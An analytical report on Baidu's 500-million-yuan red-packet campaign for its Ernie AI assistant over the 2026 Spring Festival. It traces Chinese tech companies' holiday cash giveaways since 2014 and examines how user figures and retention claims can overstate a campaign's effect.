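# Baidu's 500-million-yuan red-packet campaign for Ernie, Spring Festival 2026

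## How Chinese technology companies came to use red packets to win users, 2014–2025

Ernie is the AI assistant of Baidu, the company that runs China's dominant search engine. Over the Spring Festival of 2026, the Chinese Lunar New Year holiday, Baidu offered Ernie users 500 million yuan (about $72 million) in red packets, which are gifts of cash traditionally given in a red envelope and now often sent by phone. The campaign ran from 26 January to 12 March, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ran larger ones over the same holiday to promote their own assistants. The assistants were new products, but Chinese internet companies, including Baidu, had been handing out holiday cash for more than a decade. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* (2026) treats the 2026 campaigns as a return to an old practice with a mixed record.

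### From paper envelope to payment app

Family members have given one another red packets at Lunar New Year as a gesture of good fortune for more than 500 years, according to *The red envelope war in 2018*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD. The state broadcaster, CCTV, has also aired a variety show every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983. More than 1.1 billion people watched it in 2018, according to TechNode (2019). The evening is an unusual opportunity for companies seeking users because much of the country is watching the same programme, phone in hand, and expects to be given money.

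Unlike a paper red packet, a digital one works only inside an app, which makes it commercially useful. The recipient has to install the app and register to get the money, and usually has to enter bank details to move it out of the app. At each step the company gains something it would otherwise have to pay for through advertising, such as an installation, a phone number or a working payment account. Companies can also add other conditions. Caixin Global's *China’s Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019) reported that during the 2019 Spring Festival, ByteDance's short-video app paid users who linked their phone numbers or contacts, while a rival app from Tencent rewarded people for watching a certain number of clips.

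### WeChat, 2014 and 2015

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, showed how effective red packets could be at winning users. It had launched a payment service, WeChat Pay, in 2013. Alipay, the payment service affiliated with Alibaba, already had about 300 million registered users, and few people had a pressing reason to enter their card number again for a second service. Red packets gave them a reason, because both sender and recipient had to link a bank account, one to fund the gift and the other to withdraw it.

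WeChat users sent 40 million red packets over the 2014 Spring Festival holiday, the American venture-capital firm a16z wrote in 2020. More than 8 million people signed up for WeChat Pay and linked a bank card within seven days, according to an article carried by Tongji University (2021). The packets were mostly gifts between friends and relatives, so Tencent did not have to fund them, and each sender helped it recruit users.

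The following year Tencent paid 53 million yuan, about $8 million, to bring the scheme to the CCTV gala. At set moments in the show, viewers shook their phones to win packets funded by sponsors. They did so more than 11 billion times, according to EqualOcean's *Du Xiaoman, Bytedance, Alipay, Who Will Be the Winner of New Hongbao*, and Tongji University puts the peak at 810 million shakes in a single minute. WeChat carried 1.01 billion red packets that day. Sponsors are usually said to have contributed 500 million yuan, but a16z gives 500 million as the number of sponsored packets, so the amount is unclear.

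WeChat Pay almost certainly gained users from the red packets, but how many is also uncertain. a16z credits the 2015 gala with more than 200 million users who linked their payment details, while IMD says only "millions". Tongji University says WeChat Pay passed 300 million users within months of the 2014 holiday, before the gala partnership began. The sources therefore conflict over which holiday brought in most of the users. If the 200 million figure is roughly correct, Tencent paid the broadcaster about four US cents for each linked account.

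WeChat's example persuaded other companies because people kept using the service. Once they had linked a bank card, they could use it to pay for a taxi or split a bill, and people who received a packet from a friend were inclined to send one back. WeChat users exchanged 14.2 billion red packets on New Year's Eve 2017, and 823 million people sent or received one over six days of the 2019 holiday. In 2026 Tencent still hoped to repeat that success.

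Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, likened Tencent's move to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Alibaba outbid Tencent for the 2016 gala, paying 268.8 million yuan, five times what Tencent had paid a year earlier. Alipay also ran a game in which users collected five virtual "lucky cards", trading duplicates with friends, to win a share of a cash pool. Alipay had many payment accounts but almost no social network, and the game helped address that weakness. IMD reports that it produced 1.1 billion new friend connections. The average reward for completing the set fell from 271.66 yuan in 2016 to less than 1.2 yuan in 2017, according to a calculation published by Tongji University.

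### How to count the users a giveaway brings

Few later campaigns produced anything as durable as a linked bank card. Most companies instead reported daily, weekly or monthly active users, meaning the number of different people (in practice often different devices) that use a product at least once in that period. All three measures count someone who opened the app once, took the cash and left the same as a regular user.

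Retention is the share of users gained in a campaign who still use the product after a set period, such as a week or a month. Two accurate figures for the same campaign can differ widely if they are based on different periods or definitions of use.

Suppose an app normally has 1 million daily users, 2 million weekly users and 3 million monthly users. On New Year's Eve it gives 10 yuan each to 10 million people who have never used it. Over the next month, 300,000 of them come back at least once, with 200,000 of them using it in any given week and 100,000 on any given day.

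| Invented app | Month before | Month of the giveaway | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users, busiest day | 1.0 million | 11.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Weekly active users, busiest week | 2.0 million | 12.0 million | 2.2 million |
| Monthly active users | 3.0 million | 13.0 million | 3.3 million |

The company can truthfully announce that daily users rose elevenfold and monthly users more than quadrupled. The monthly figure is especially flattering because it counts one evening's visitors for the whole month. Only 3% of the new users came back. The giveaway cost 100 million yuan, or 10 yuan for each new user at the peak and about 333 yuan for each one who returned.

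Recruiters seem to know that many of the people they sign up won't keep using the app. *从硅谷到春晚* (2026), an essay on promotional giveaways published on the portal NetEase, describes street teams in China who earned 10 to 20 yuan for each passer-by they persuaded to download an app. When some platforms later offered to pay only if the person opened the app the next day or logged in seven days running, the teams turned the work down.

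Even good retention can overstate a subsidy's effect, since some of the people who stay would have come without the money. The essay on 网易 gives the example of a subsidy that brings in 10 million new users, 6 million of whom would have arrived within three months anyway. The subsidy has then added only 4 million, and each cost two and a half times what the company thinks. A company can measure the effect directly by withholding the subsidy from a small random group of eligible users, commonly around 5%, and comparing them with the rest a month or two later. It can instead estimate from past growth how many would have come anyway, but that works poorly at Spring Festival, when behaviour is already unusual and competitors are handing out money too.

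Outsiders cannot run such an experiment, and companies choose which of their own counts to publish. The usual check is QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm that estimates app use independently of the companies. It reports regularly on individual apps and the whole market, and in its autumn 2026 report it put the monthly users of China's entire mobile internet at 1.281 billion (龚, 2026, *红果用户量首次超过豆包，不能简单理解为AI输给短剧*). It also estimates how long people spend in each app, and the broker Nomura has used those figures in its research (小明呸呸呸, 2026, *红果打败了爱优腾芒，抖音却急着说自己没赢*). Companies themselves quote QuestMobile when its figures favour them, as Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, did for one of Baidu's video apps on the company's February 2019 results call (StatementDog, *百度 (BIDU) 2018 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

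### Baidu at the 2019 gala

That call came shortly after Baidu's own turn as the gala's exclusive red-packet partner. Baidu had wanted the role to gain users for its main search app, the Baidu App, which averaged 151 million daily users in September 2018 against about 1 billion for WeChat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu seeks to play catch up in mobile app race*. Many people also reached Baidu's search engine through other companies' browsers and, as Li told analysts, thought they were already using the Baidu App. The campaign was meant to move them to the app.

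Baidu's 2019 Spring Gala campaign lasted eight days and ended with four rounds of play during the show on 4 February. Viewers could collect packets through the Baidu App and several sister products, including Baidu Maps and the video service iQiyi. The prizes included 100,000 smart speakers and 10 million packets of 20.19 yuan each, to match the year. Tencent had built its own payment service on red packets shared through WeChat. It blocked links to Baidu's campaign on WeChat, saying they broke the app's rules on inducements, according to Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019).

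Accounts of the cost vary by a factor of two, but the best-supported figure is 1.9 billion yuan. Campaign Asia printed it within a week of the show. In May, Baidu's chief financial officer, Herman Yu, gave the same sum for the New Year red packets, according to *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing* (Liao, 2019). Other sources gave lower figures. a16z put the cost at $134 million, about 900 million yuan at the exchange rate then, Caixin Global reported 1 billion yuan over the whole holiday, and China Internet Watch (2019) gave 1.2 billion for the gala alone. Some of the lower figures probably cover only the night of the gala, though that does not explain Caixin's, which covers the whole holiday.

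So many people tried to download the Baidu App during the show that several phone makers' app stores failed. Huawei's and Samsung's were stuck for about twelve minutes, according to Gizchina's *Baidu App download traffic crashed the App Stores of major manufacturers*. Baidu reported that daily users rose from 160 million to 300 million and that its packets drew 20.8 billion interactions. Li told analysts that "tens of millions" of people had taken part in the giveaway, which is hard to reconcile with 300 million users on the night unless he was speaking loosely or counting only those who won something.

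To withdraw the money, users had to provide personal information and link a bank card to Du Xiaoman Financial. Getting users to link cards had built WeChat's payment business, but Baidu had divested Du Xiaoman the year before. On the February call, Citigroup analyst Alicia Yap asked how many people had linked a card. Li did not give a number for this or for the retention rate, which he called "very satisfactory."

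The Baidu App had 161 million daily users in December 2018, before the 2019 gala, and 174 million in March 2019, after it, according to Baidu (2019) and the earlier call. In the call transcribed in AllMind's *BIDU Q1 2019 Earnings Call*, Yu argued from the March figure that people had come back after the holiday and that the campaign had therefore worked. No retention rate for the period after the gala can be traced to Baidu or to a named outside measurer.

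Baidu's daily users jumped by some 140 million at the campaign's peak, but by March they were only 13 million above December, so more than nine-tenths of the jump had gone. The campaign did not account for all of the remaining 13 million. Baidu's published growth rates imply that daily users rose from about 130 million in December 2017 to 136 million in March 2018, a gain of 6 million over a winter with no gala partnership. Using that rise as a crude baseline, the campaign might account for 7 million extra daily users, at a cost of roughly 270 yuan each. The true number could be lower, because growth was already speeding up before the gala. But the campaign may also have kept somewhat more users than this suggests, since a daily count would mostly miss people who opened the app once a week.

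Baidu reported a net loss of 327 million yuan for the first quarter of 2019, its first quarterly loss since listing in 2005. Yu blamed the gala campaign and heavier losses at iQiyi. The red packets alone cost nearly six times as much as the company lost that quarter. Yu still called the campaign a success, and the company said it would earn back its early marketing spending over the time the new users stayed.

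Baidu kept running red-packet campaigns, though on a smaller scale for a time. In January 2020 it offered 500 million yuan, the same sum it would put behind Ernie six years later, while the short-video app Kuaishou took over the gala with 1 billion and ByteDance's Douyin offered 2 billion, Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. In 2021 Baidu raised its offer to 2.2 billion yuan, against 2 billion from Douyin and 2.1 billion from Kuaishou. By then many users were complaining that the advertised totals kept growing while their own share shrank. According to Dao Insights, critics called Baidu's earlier campaigns expensive and clumsy.

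Chinese companies kept using subsidies to win users up to the food-delivery price war of 2025, and they judged the results in much the same way throughout. The essay on 网易 reviews a decade of published post-mortems, which nearly always measured daily users, place in the app rankings, and how many people stayed after the subsidies ended. Hardly anyone asked how many of the new users would have come without the subsidies.

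## Ernie's position before the campaign, March 2023 to January 2026

Baidu entered the 2026 Spring Festival with Ernie, the oldest of China's major chatbots and, by Baidu's own count, one of the most widely used. Baidu led the market in 2023 but lost that lead within about a year. By January 2026, its claim to a large audience rested mainly on a button in its search app, and very little on the separate chatbot app it had started with.

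### The early lead, 2023–2024

Baidu began testing its chatbot in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to the public that August, according to Tang's *Baidu to Turn AI Model Ernie Bot Free-of-Charge From April 1* (2025). Baidu named the chatbot Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese and Ernie Bot in English. In October Robin Li presented a new model, ERNIE 4.0, and told an audience in Beijing that it had caught up with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. By then Ernie Bot had more than 45 million users, according to Fortune (2023). A month later Baidu began charging 49.9 yuan (about $7) a month for access to its newest model, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek’s Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025).

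The user totals that Baidu announced then climbed quickly, from 100 million in December 2023 to 200 million in April 2024 and 300 million by the end of June (TechNode, 2024). By November 2024 the total was 430 million, according to *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025). Levi Li (2025), in *ByteDance outpaces Alibaba, Baidu*, describes the 430 million as registered users. Unlike a count of monthly or daily users, that total includes anyone who signed up in 2023 and never came back.

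Outside estimates of use were far lower. AICPB, a website that tracks traffic to AI services, counted 14.9 million visits to Ernie Bot's app and website in March 2024, DT Next reported. Even if every visit had come from a different person, that would be only about 7% of the 200 million users Baidu announced the following month. Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, had 12.6 million visits in March and was growing much faster.

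Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said in June 2024 that Ernie Bot was handling 500 million queries a day. Based on AICPB's March count, that would be about 1,000 queries per visit. Baidu also sold corporate clients access to its models through its cloud service, so the 500 million probably included their queries, and perhaps those from Baidu's other products.

ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had overtaken Ernie Bot by the spring of 2024. By April it had nearly 9 million downloads to Ernie Bot's 8 million, and it led in monthly users on Apple devices, with just over 4 million. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance itself counted 26 million monthly users across all phones and computers.

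The gap in downloads then widened. In December 2024 people downloaded Doubao 9.9 million times and Ernie Bot 611,619 times. Ernie Bot's downloads had peaked at 1.5 million in September 2023. Levi Li attributes the decline to a lack of meaningful updates and to newer competitors with more appealing features. Few people paid for Ernie Bot either. The research firm Sensor Tower put its revenue from in-app purchases and subscriptions since launch at less than $500,000, or at most about 70,000 monthly payments of $7. Subscriptions bought on the website would be extra.

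### Free access and changing names

In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released a free chatbot app, and its website drew 278 million visits that month. On 13 February Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April. The company said this was possible because its models had become cheaper to run, and its shares closed 5.5% higher in Hong Kong. Yicai's *Baidu Launches Free Ernie Bot, New Reasoning Model to Rival GPT, DeepSeek-R1* reports that Baidu made the chatbot free early, on 16 March, and released two new models, ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE X1, the same day.

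Baidu had by then fallen behind and was trying to catch up. Doubao had 78.6 million monthly users and DeepSeek 33.7 million, with Ernie well behind both, according to Reuters figures that Xataka On cited in early 2025. Dropping the subscription cost Baidu little because few people had paid for it. But Baidu would now have to make money from Ernie indirectly, chiefly by keeping users who might otherwise take their questions elsewhere.

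Baidu changed the product's name repeatedly. On 4 September 2024 it renamed the app Wenxiaoyan and added AI search functions, according to Zhou's *Baidu Wen Xiaoyan enters a new battlefield*. Analytics India Magazine's *Baidu Brings Search Features to ERNIE Bot, Now Known as Wenxiaoyan* reported that the app had just over ten million monthly users at the time, most of them young. That is about 2% of the 430 million registered users Baidu reported two months later, though the larger figure may also include people who used only the website.

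The website kept its original name, and 經濟通 (2025) reported that a year later Baidu was still directing users to "Wenxin Yiyan" on the web and "Wenxiaoyan" on their phones. By 20 November 2025 the app was called Wenxin, the name the technology news site DoNews used when it reported that the app's head had left the post. Baidu had meanwhile added a separate chatbot, Wenxin Assistant (Ernie Assistant in English), to its search products. Some English-language articles still call both the app and the assistant Ernie Bot, so readers can easily mistake figures for one as figures for the other.

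Baidu also had a new model to promote, ERNIE 5.0, which it unveiled at its annual conference on 13 November 2025. Its announcement focused on the model's "natively omni-modal" design, in which a single system handles text, images, audio and video together (Baidu, 2025). The full version followed on 22 January 2026, four days before the red-packet campaign began. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. Baidu said it outperformed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 High across more than 40 benchmarks, but both companies had already released successors to those models.

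### The button in the Baidu App

People have to download the standalone Ernie app, which contains only the chatbot. Ernie Assistant is built into the Baidu App, where a button in the middle of the bottom row opens it, and into Baidu's search on personal computers. Hwang reports that users can book flights, order food, look up health and legal information, and make images or videos with it, partly through links to outside services such as Meituan, JD.com and Trip.com. They can also choose which model answers them, including DeepSeek's, so Ernie Assistant's popularity is not quite the same as that of Baidu's own models.

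A third kind of AI appears in the search results. In July 2025, Baidu completed what it called its biggest search redesign in ten years, changing both the search box and the results page, according to Huanqiu. One feature, Baikan, puts an image and an AI-written answer in the results, so people can read AI output in the Baidu App without opening the chatbot.

*Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*, adapted from an article in the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, gives the fullest argument for building Ernie into search, though it makes Baidu's case more than it examines it. Cheng argues that a rival has to persuade people to download an app, register and remember to open it, whereas someone already searching on Baidu can switch to Ernie with one tap. Sending existing users to the chatbot also costs Baidu almost nothing extra. Cheng compares this with Google, which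 built its Gemini assistant into Gmail and Android and, according to Google, reached many more people that way than through a separate app. In his first internal address of 2026, Robin Li likewise named search agents as the main focus among four kinds of AI agent that Baidu was developing.

The argument about downloads is good, as Baidu's expensive 2019 gala campaign had shown. Cheng is less convincing on how well the strategy was working. The article lists Doubao, Ernie and Qwen (Alibaba's assistant) as the three remaining contenders, leaving out DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao, although QuestMobile estimated that both had more weekly users than Qwen in December 2025. It also compares Doubao's daily users with Ernie's monthly users. Cheng does accept that it is unclear whether the approach will win.

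The most obvious drawback of putting the chatbot inside a search app is that Ernie Assistant can grow only among people who use Baidu's products, which excludes anyone who has given up Baidu for Doubao. Baidu's user base was still huge, but it had stopped growing. The Baidu App had 708 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and 679 million in December. The drop may have been seasonal, since the December figure was level with the year before.

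People are also less likely to form a habit of using Ernie when it is inside the Baidu App. They usually open the app to search, and may tap the Ernie button only by accident or when the ordinary results disappoint them. They may not think of themselves as Ernie users. People who install a separate chatbot app have already decided they want one, and its icon stays on their phone as a reminder.

Baidu makes much of its money from advertisements shown among search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. A start-up such as DeepSeek has no search advertising revenue to lose. Lin's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* describes Baidu's aim as protecting, and possibly expanding, the activity it can make money from as search moves from showing links to completing tasks. Management gave few figures on when that would produce revenue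 or how much.

Because most potential users of Ernie Assistant already had the Baidu App, a red-packet giveaway could attract their attention for a few days but would bring in relatively few new installations, which Baidu had sought in 2019. Its success would depend almost entirely on whether those users kept pressing the button.

### What Baidu's 202 million users are

On 20 January 2026, six days before the campaign began, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with Baidu's internal affairs as saying that Ernie Assistant had passed 200 million monthly active users. Baidu (2026) published the official figure of 202 million for December 2025 in its annual results on 26 February. The standalone app is far smaller, with a few million weekly users over the holiday by QuestMobile's estimate.

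Baidu did not define a user when it published the 202 million figure, and it noted that its operating figures came from unaudited internal records. A user of a separate app is usually someone who has at least opened it, but users of a chatbot behind a button can be counted in more ways. Baidu could count everyone who opened the chat window, or only those who typed a question. It could include people who followed a link there from a search result, or even those who read an AI-written answer without leaving the results page. Counting this last group would make a large share of ordinary searchers Ernie users without any change in what they do.

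Lin puts Ernie Assistant's users at roughly 30% of the Baidu App's (202 million out of 679 million). This is an upper estimate of the share of Baidu App users who used the assistant, because some of the 202 million may have used it on a computer and never opened the app that month.

A monthly total also doesn't measure how often people used the assistant. With 202 million users in December, Ernie Assistant could have averaged anywhere from 6.5 million daily users, if each person used it on only one day, to 202 million, if everyone used it every day. Baidu's results gave no daily figure for the assistant, so the actual average can't be determined. The 202 million figure isn't comparable with the app's ten million monthly users in September 2024 either, because much of the difference comes from counting a different product.

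### Rivals on the eve of the campaign

Doubao was the largest standalone assistant in China. QuestMobile estimated that it had 155 million weekly users in December 2025, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek. Yuanbao came third, followed by AQ, a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Qwen, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025). The standalone Ernie app was not in the top five.

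Estimates of Doubao's daily audience differ by a factor of about four. Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Doubao App Surpasses 100 Million Daily Active Users*, citing 36Kr, reported in December that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users. According to Particle's *Doubao Tops 100 Million Holiday Users*, AICPB's data show it passing 100 million only on 16 February 2026, the night of the CCTV gala, at roughly four times its level earlier that month, which implies about 25 million a day before the gala. QuestMobile's figure of 155 million weekly users is compatible with both estimates. The average weekly user would have opened Doubao on four or five days a week if the daily audience was 100 million, and on about one day if it was 25 million.

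Qwen was the newest of the major brands. On 17 November 2025 Alibaba renamed its existing Tongyi app Qianwen, or Qwen in English, and repositioned it as a way to use services such as maps, shopping and health care, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China’s Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025). Within two months Alibaba claimed more than 100 million monthly users.

| Assistant | Users | Measure and date | Who counted |
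|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Assistant | 202 million | Monthly, December 2025 | Baidu |
| Doubao | 155 million | Weekly, December 2025 | QuestMobile |
| Doubao | More than 100 million | Daily, December 2025 | 36Kr, from unnamed sources |
| Doubao | About 25 million | Daily, early February 2026 | AICPB (implied) |
| DeepSeek | About 80 million | Weekly, December 2025 | QuestMobile (implied) |
| Yuanbao | Fewer than DeepSeek, more than Qwen | Weekly, December 2025 | QuestMobile |
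| Qwen | More than 100 million | Monthly, by January 2026 | Alibaba |

By the companies' own figures, Ernie Assistant had about twice as many monthly users as Qwen. It may or may not have had more than Doubao, whose monthly total was at least its 155 million weekly users and probably a good deal higher. But everyone counted for Doubao and Qwen had at least opened a product whose main purpose was AI. The number of people who similarly chose to open Ernie Assistant and ask a question could be close to 202 million or well below it.

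### Why Baidu needed Ernie to succeed

Baidu's revenue fell 3% in 2025, to 129.1 billion yuan ($18.5 billion). The company blamed its "legacy business", which is mainly traditional advertising in search and news feeds. Its online advertising revenue fell 18% year on year in the third quarter. Revenue from what Baidu calls its AI-powered business grew 48% over the year, from 27 billion to 40 billion yuan. Revenue from the rest of the company, including the video service iQiyi, therefore fell by about 17 billion yuan, or 16%.

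| AI-powered business | 2024, billion yuan | 2025, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 14.8 | 19.8 | 34% |
| AI applications | 9.8 | 10.2 | 5% |
| AI-native marketing | 2.4 | 9.8 | 301% |
| Total | 27.0 | 40.0 | 48% |

The 48% figure makes Baidu's performance look somewhat better than it was. More than half of the 13 billion yuan increase came from "AI-native marketing", which is advertising in newer forms, such as AI agents that answer customers for a business and computer-generated presenters who sell goods on video. Some advertisers were probably moving money from Baidu's old formats to its new ones, so the same spending would appear as a decline in one line and growth in another. Lin calls the new presentation of the accounts "partly cosmetic", though useful for showing where revenue comes from.

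Ernie Assistant has no revenue line of its own. Baidu's revenue from AI applications, mainly subscriptions to its document library, Wenku, and its online storage service, grew by only 5%. Baidu reported the assistant's 202 million users under AI-native marketing, next to the user count for the Baidu App. This fits the no-download strategy, which uses Ernie to keep people on Baidu search so that the company can keep selling access to them.

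Baidu's net income fell from 23.8 billion yuan in 2024 to 5.6 billion in 2025, mostly because it wrote down long-lived assets by 16.2 billion. It still held 294.1 billion yuan in cash and investments at the end of 2025. The 500 million yuan for the red packets equaled about 2% of its selling, general and administrative expenses for that year. Tencent had reportedly spent nearly 6 billion yuan, about twelve times as much, on marketing Yuanbao in the first half of 2025.

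## How Baidu's 500-million-yuan campaign worked, 25 January to 12 March 2026

Tencent and Baidu both announced red-packet campaigns for their AI assistants on Sunday, 25 January 2026, and Baidu started paying out the next day, according to Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Tencent announced first and Baidu soon followed, according to *2026年春节红包大战打响* (杨, 2026) in the China Securities Journal. Tencent's payouts began on 1 February, six days after Baidu's. Huanqiu called Baidu's campaign the earliest of the season that people in China could join.

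Baidu followed Tencent quickly, but it can hardly have improvised the campaign, because it already had a story game with nearly 200 AI effects and four rounds of card collecting ready. Tencent's news may have determined the day Baidu announced its plans, but Baidu must have decided to hand out money at Spring Festival well before then.

*Chinese AI apps turn to cash handouts to lure users*, published by the American news site Semafor on 26 January 2026, described Tencent's and Baidu's red packets as incentives to sign up. That description fits Tencent, which was promoting an app that people had to download, better than Baidu, which mainly needed existing Baidu App users to press the Ernie button.

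The campaign lasted 46 days, and 24 of them fell on or after Lunar New Year's Day, 17 February. Tencent's campaign ended on that day, and Baidu's own 2019 gala campaign had lasted only eight days. A long campaign gives people more chances to come back, but it leaves less of a fixed sum for each day. It also makes Baidu's user numbers for the period harder to interpret. Baidu was still paying people to use Ernie in early March, after the public holiday, so a count from that week would not measure how many stayed without the money.

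Dao Insights sees the campaign as a sign that Baidu believed its AI was finally ready for a mass audience, after criticism that its earlier products felt unready. That may be so, but the size of the pool is weak evidence for it, because Baidu had offered the same sum in 2020, as Qu reported, when it had no chatbot to promote.

### What users had to do

People had to use Ernie within the Baidu App to get a share of the money, according to the Global Times (2026). They did not need the standalone Ernie app, so the campaign could bring Ernie Assistant many users without adding any to the standalone app. App-store rankings would not reflect most of the effect, since people who already had the Baidu App did not need to download anything.

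The main attraction was a story game called "Fantasy Life", in which people tried out AI effects to earn red packets. There were nearly 200 effects, enough for about four new ones on each day of the campaign. 杨 also describes four rounds of card collecting, with a 10,000-yuan prize for the first 1,000 people to complete a set of rare cards. One card was "马上发财", a pun for the Year of the Horse that means both "get rich right away" and "get rich on horseback".

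Social Agent's *2026年春节AI应用福利活动与营销策略深度分析报告* (2026) gives more detail on the smaller activities. An AI tool wrote this market report, so it should be read with some caution, but it lists the press articles it draws on. In one game people guessed a password from a picture of a horse, and in another they solved lantern riddles, a traditional holiday pastime. People could also use Ernie to compose Spring Festival couplets (paired lines of verse that families hang beside their doors), make family portraits and produce greeting videos.

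Baidu could count people as active users whether they used Ernie to write a greeting to a relative or played a game of guessing a password from a picture of a horse. Writing a greeting was a task that might come up again, but the game might have taught people only where the Ernie button was.

The campaign could also give Baidu personal data about participants. Caixin notes that Chinese internet companies use holiday giveaways to obtain such data as well as traffic. A tool for making family portraits would presumably need family photographs, which are as personal as the bank details Baidu asked for in 2019, though users would provide the photographs to get a portrait, whereas they gave bank details to receive money.

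The card game resembled Alipay's lucky-card game of 2016, but Baidu fixed the top prize and limited the number of winners, whereas Alipay split a pool among everyone who finished. Baidu's design made the prize easy to advertise and rewarded people who started early and played often. It would also have suited organised bonus hunters, who can put in more time and use more accounts than an ordinary family. Once 1,000 people had finished, everyone else lost the main reason to keep collecting, but a new round would give them another chance.

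杨's wording leaves it unclear whether Baidu offered 1,000 top prizes in total or 1,000 in each round. If there were only 1,000 in total, Baidu would have needed to hold some back for the later rounds, or fast players could have taken them all in the first. China Economic Review's *China’s tech giants to hand out millions for Lunar New Year*, which summarises Caixin's article, gives 10,000 yuan as the maximum per person. That cap would stop a top-prize winner from collecting again in a later round, but it doesn't show how many winners there were.

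Baidu also offered iPhones and televisions, according to AFP's *Chinese tech giants trade cash for AI buzz* (2026), which doesn't say how many. On 30 January Huanqiu reported, citing Baidu, that the largest single red packet was 6,666 yuan. This is compatible with a 10,000-yuan maximum if the 6,666 yuan came from an ordinary draw and only card collectors could win the larger sum. Six is a lucky number in China, so Baidu probably chose the amount in advance.

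Across the various companies' campaigns, registered users had daily chances to win red packets that were usually worth only a few cents, according to AFP. Many of Baidu's packets in 2019 were worth about 20 yuan.

The conditions for withdrawing money are harder to establish. 杨 notes that Tencent's users could move their winnings straight into their WeChat balance, but gives no equivalent terms for Baidu. A minimum withdrawal would have mattered a good deal because most packets were so small. If Baidu had required a balance of 10 yuan, for example, someone winning 0.2 yuan a day would have finished the 46 days with 9.2 yuan and been unable to withdraw it. An expiry date or a requirement to link a bank card would also have reduced the amount Baidu paid out.

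### What 500 million yuan amounts to

If Baidu had divided the 500 million yuan equally among Ernie Assistant's 202 million monthly users, each would have received about 2.5 yuan, or 36 US cents, for the whole campaign.

| People sharing the pool equally | Each person's total | Each person's daily amount over 46 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 yuan | 10.87 yuan |
| 202 million (Ernie Assistant's monthly users) | 2.48 yuan | 0.05 yuan |
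| 679 million (the Baidu App's monthly users) | 0.74 yuan | 0.02 yuan |

More than a million users took part on the first day, according to Huanqiu, which dates that day to 27 January, one day later than the other accounts. Social Agent's report also gives more than a million by 27 January, but it counts instances of participation, so one person could account for several. Either way, the opening turnout was only about 0.5% of the assistant's monthly users, so those who took part had fewer people to compete with for the money.

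The top cash prizes used up little of the pool. A thousand prizes of 10,000 yuan cost 10 million yuan, or 2% of the total. If Baidu awarded a thousand in each of the four rounds, they cost 40 million, or 8%. The remaining 460 million to 490 million yuan averages 2.3 to 2.4 yuan for each of the 202 million monthly users, only slightly less than the average for the whole pool. Baidu could therefore advertise prizes that were large for a phone game without taking much from the ordinary packets.

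The cost of the iPhones and televisions is unknown, and it is unclear whether Baidu counted them as part of the 500 million yuan. The Global Times describes the whole sum as cash red packets, which would make the goods additional. AFP mentions the goods and the 500 million in the same sentence, which suggests that the sum included them.

It is also unclear how Baidu could have used up the rest of the pool with such small packets. If they averaged 0.2 yuan, or about three US cents, Baidu would have had to hand out at least 2.3 billion of them, or about 50 million a day. A million participants would each have had to collect 50 a day. Participation may have risen greatly after the opening, Baidu's packets may have been bigger than AFP's general description of the campaigns suggests, or Baidu may not have paid out the full amount.

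An announced pool is the amount a company offers, and the amount it pays depends on how many people take part, complete the tasks and withdraw their winnings. Baidu's finance chief disclosed the cost of the 2019 red packets after that campaign ended. In 2026, Baidu held a results call on 26 February, two weeks before the Ernie campaign ended. Neither Robin Li nor the new finance chief, Haijian He, mentioned red packets in the prepared remarks transcribed in Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The call covered the final quarter of 2025, so they had no obligation to discuss a cost that would fall in the next quarter.

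Baidu could easily have afforded to pay out the full 500 million yuan, which is about 8% of its selling, general and administrative expenses in an average quarter. Spread evenly over the campaign, the sum comes to about 11 million yuan a day, compared with roughly 240 million a day for the eight-day campaign in 2019. Management had to explain the 2019 campaign to investors, but would not have to do so for one on this scale.

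The 2019 campaign cost roughly an estimated 270 yuan for each extra daily user who stayed. At that rate, 500 million yuan would add fewer than 2 million such users. Baidu had reason to hope for a better result this time, because people who already had the Baidu App did not have to install anything. But people who started using Ernie just by tapping a button might also be quick to stop.

### The Beijing gala and OpenClaw

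Baidu also advertised Ernie on television, though on a smaller show than in 2019. It was "chief AI partner" of Beijing Television's Spring Festival gala and planned AI activities around the show, according to Social Agent's report, which cites articles from the business outlets Jiemian and 21st Century Business Herald. ByteDance's cloud business had taken the equivalent role at the CCTV gala. It is not known how much Baidu paid for the Beijing partnership or whether the money came out of the 500 million yuan.

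During the holiday Baidu also added OpenClaw, a newly popular open-source agent developed outside the company, to the Baidu App. Agent software lets an AI model carry out tasks using other programs as well as answer questions. Li told analysts on the February call that users could now reach OpenClaw with one click, and that this gave almost half of China's population easy access because the app had around 700 million monthly users.

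Li was describing how many people could have opened OpenClaw, which may be very different from how many did. He gave no figure for actual use in his prepared remarks. He also did not present OpenClaw as part of the red-packet campaign, and people could presumably try it without earning anything.

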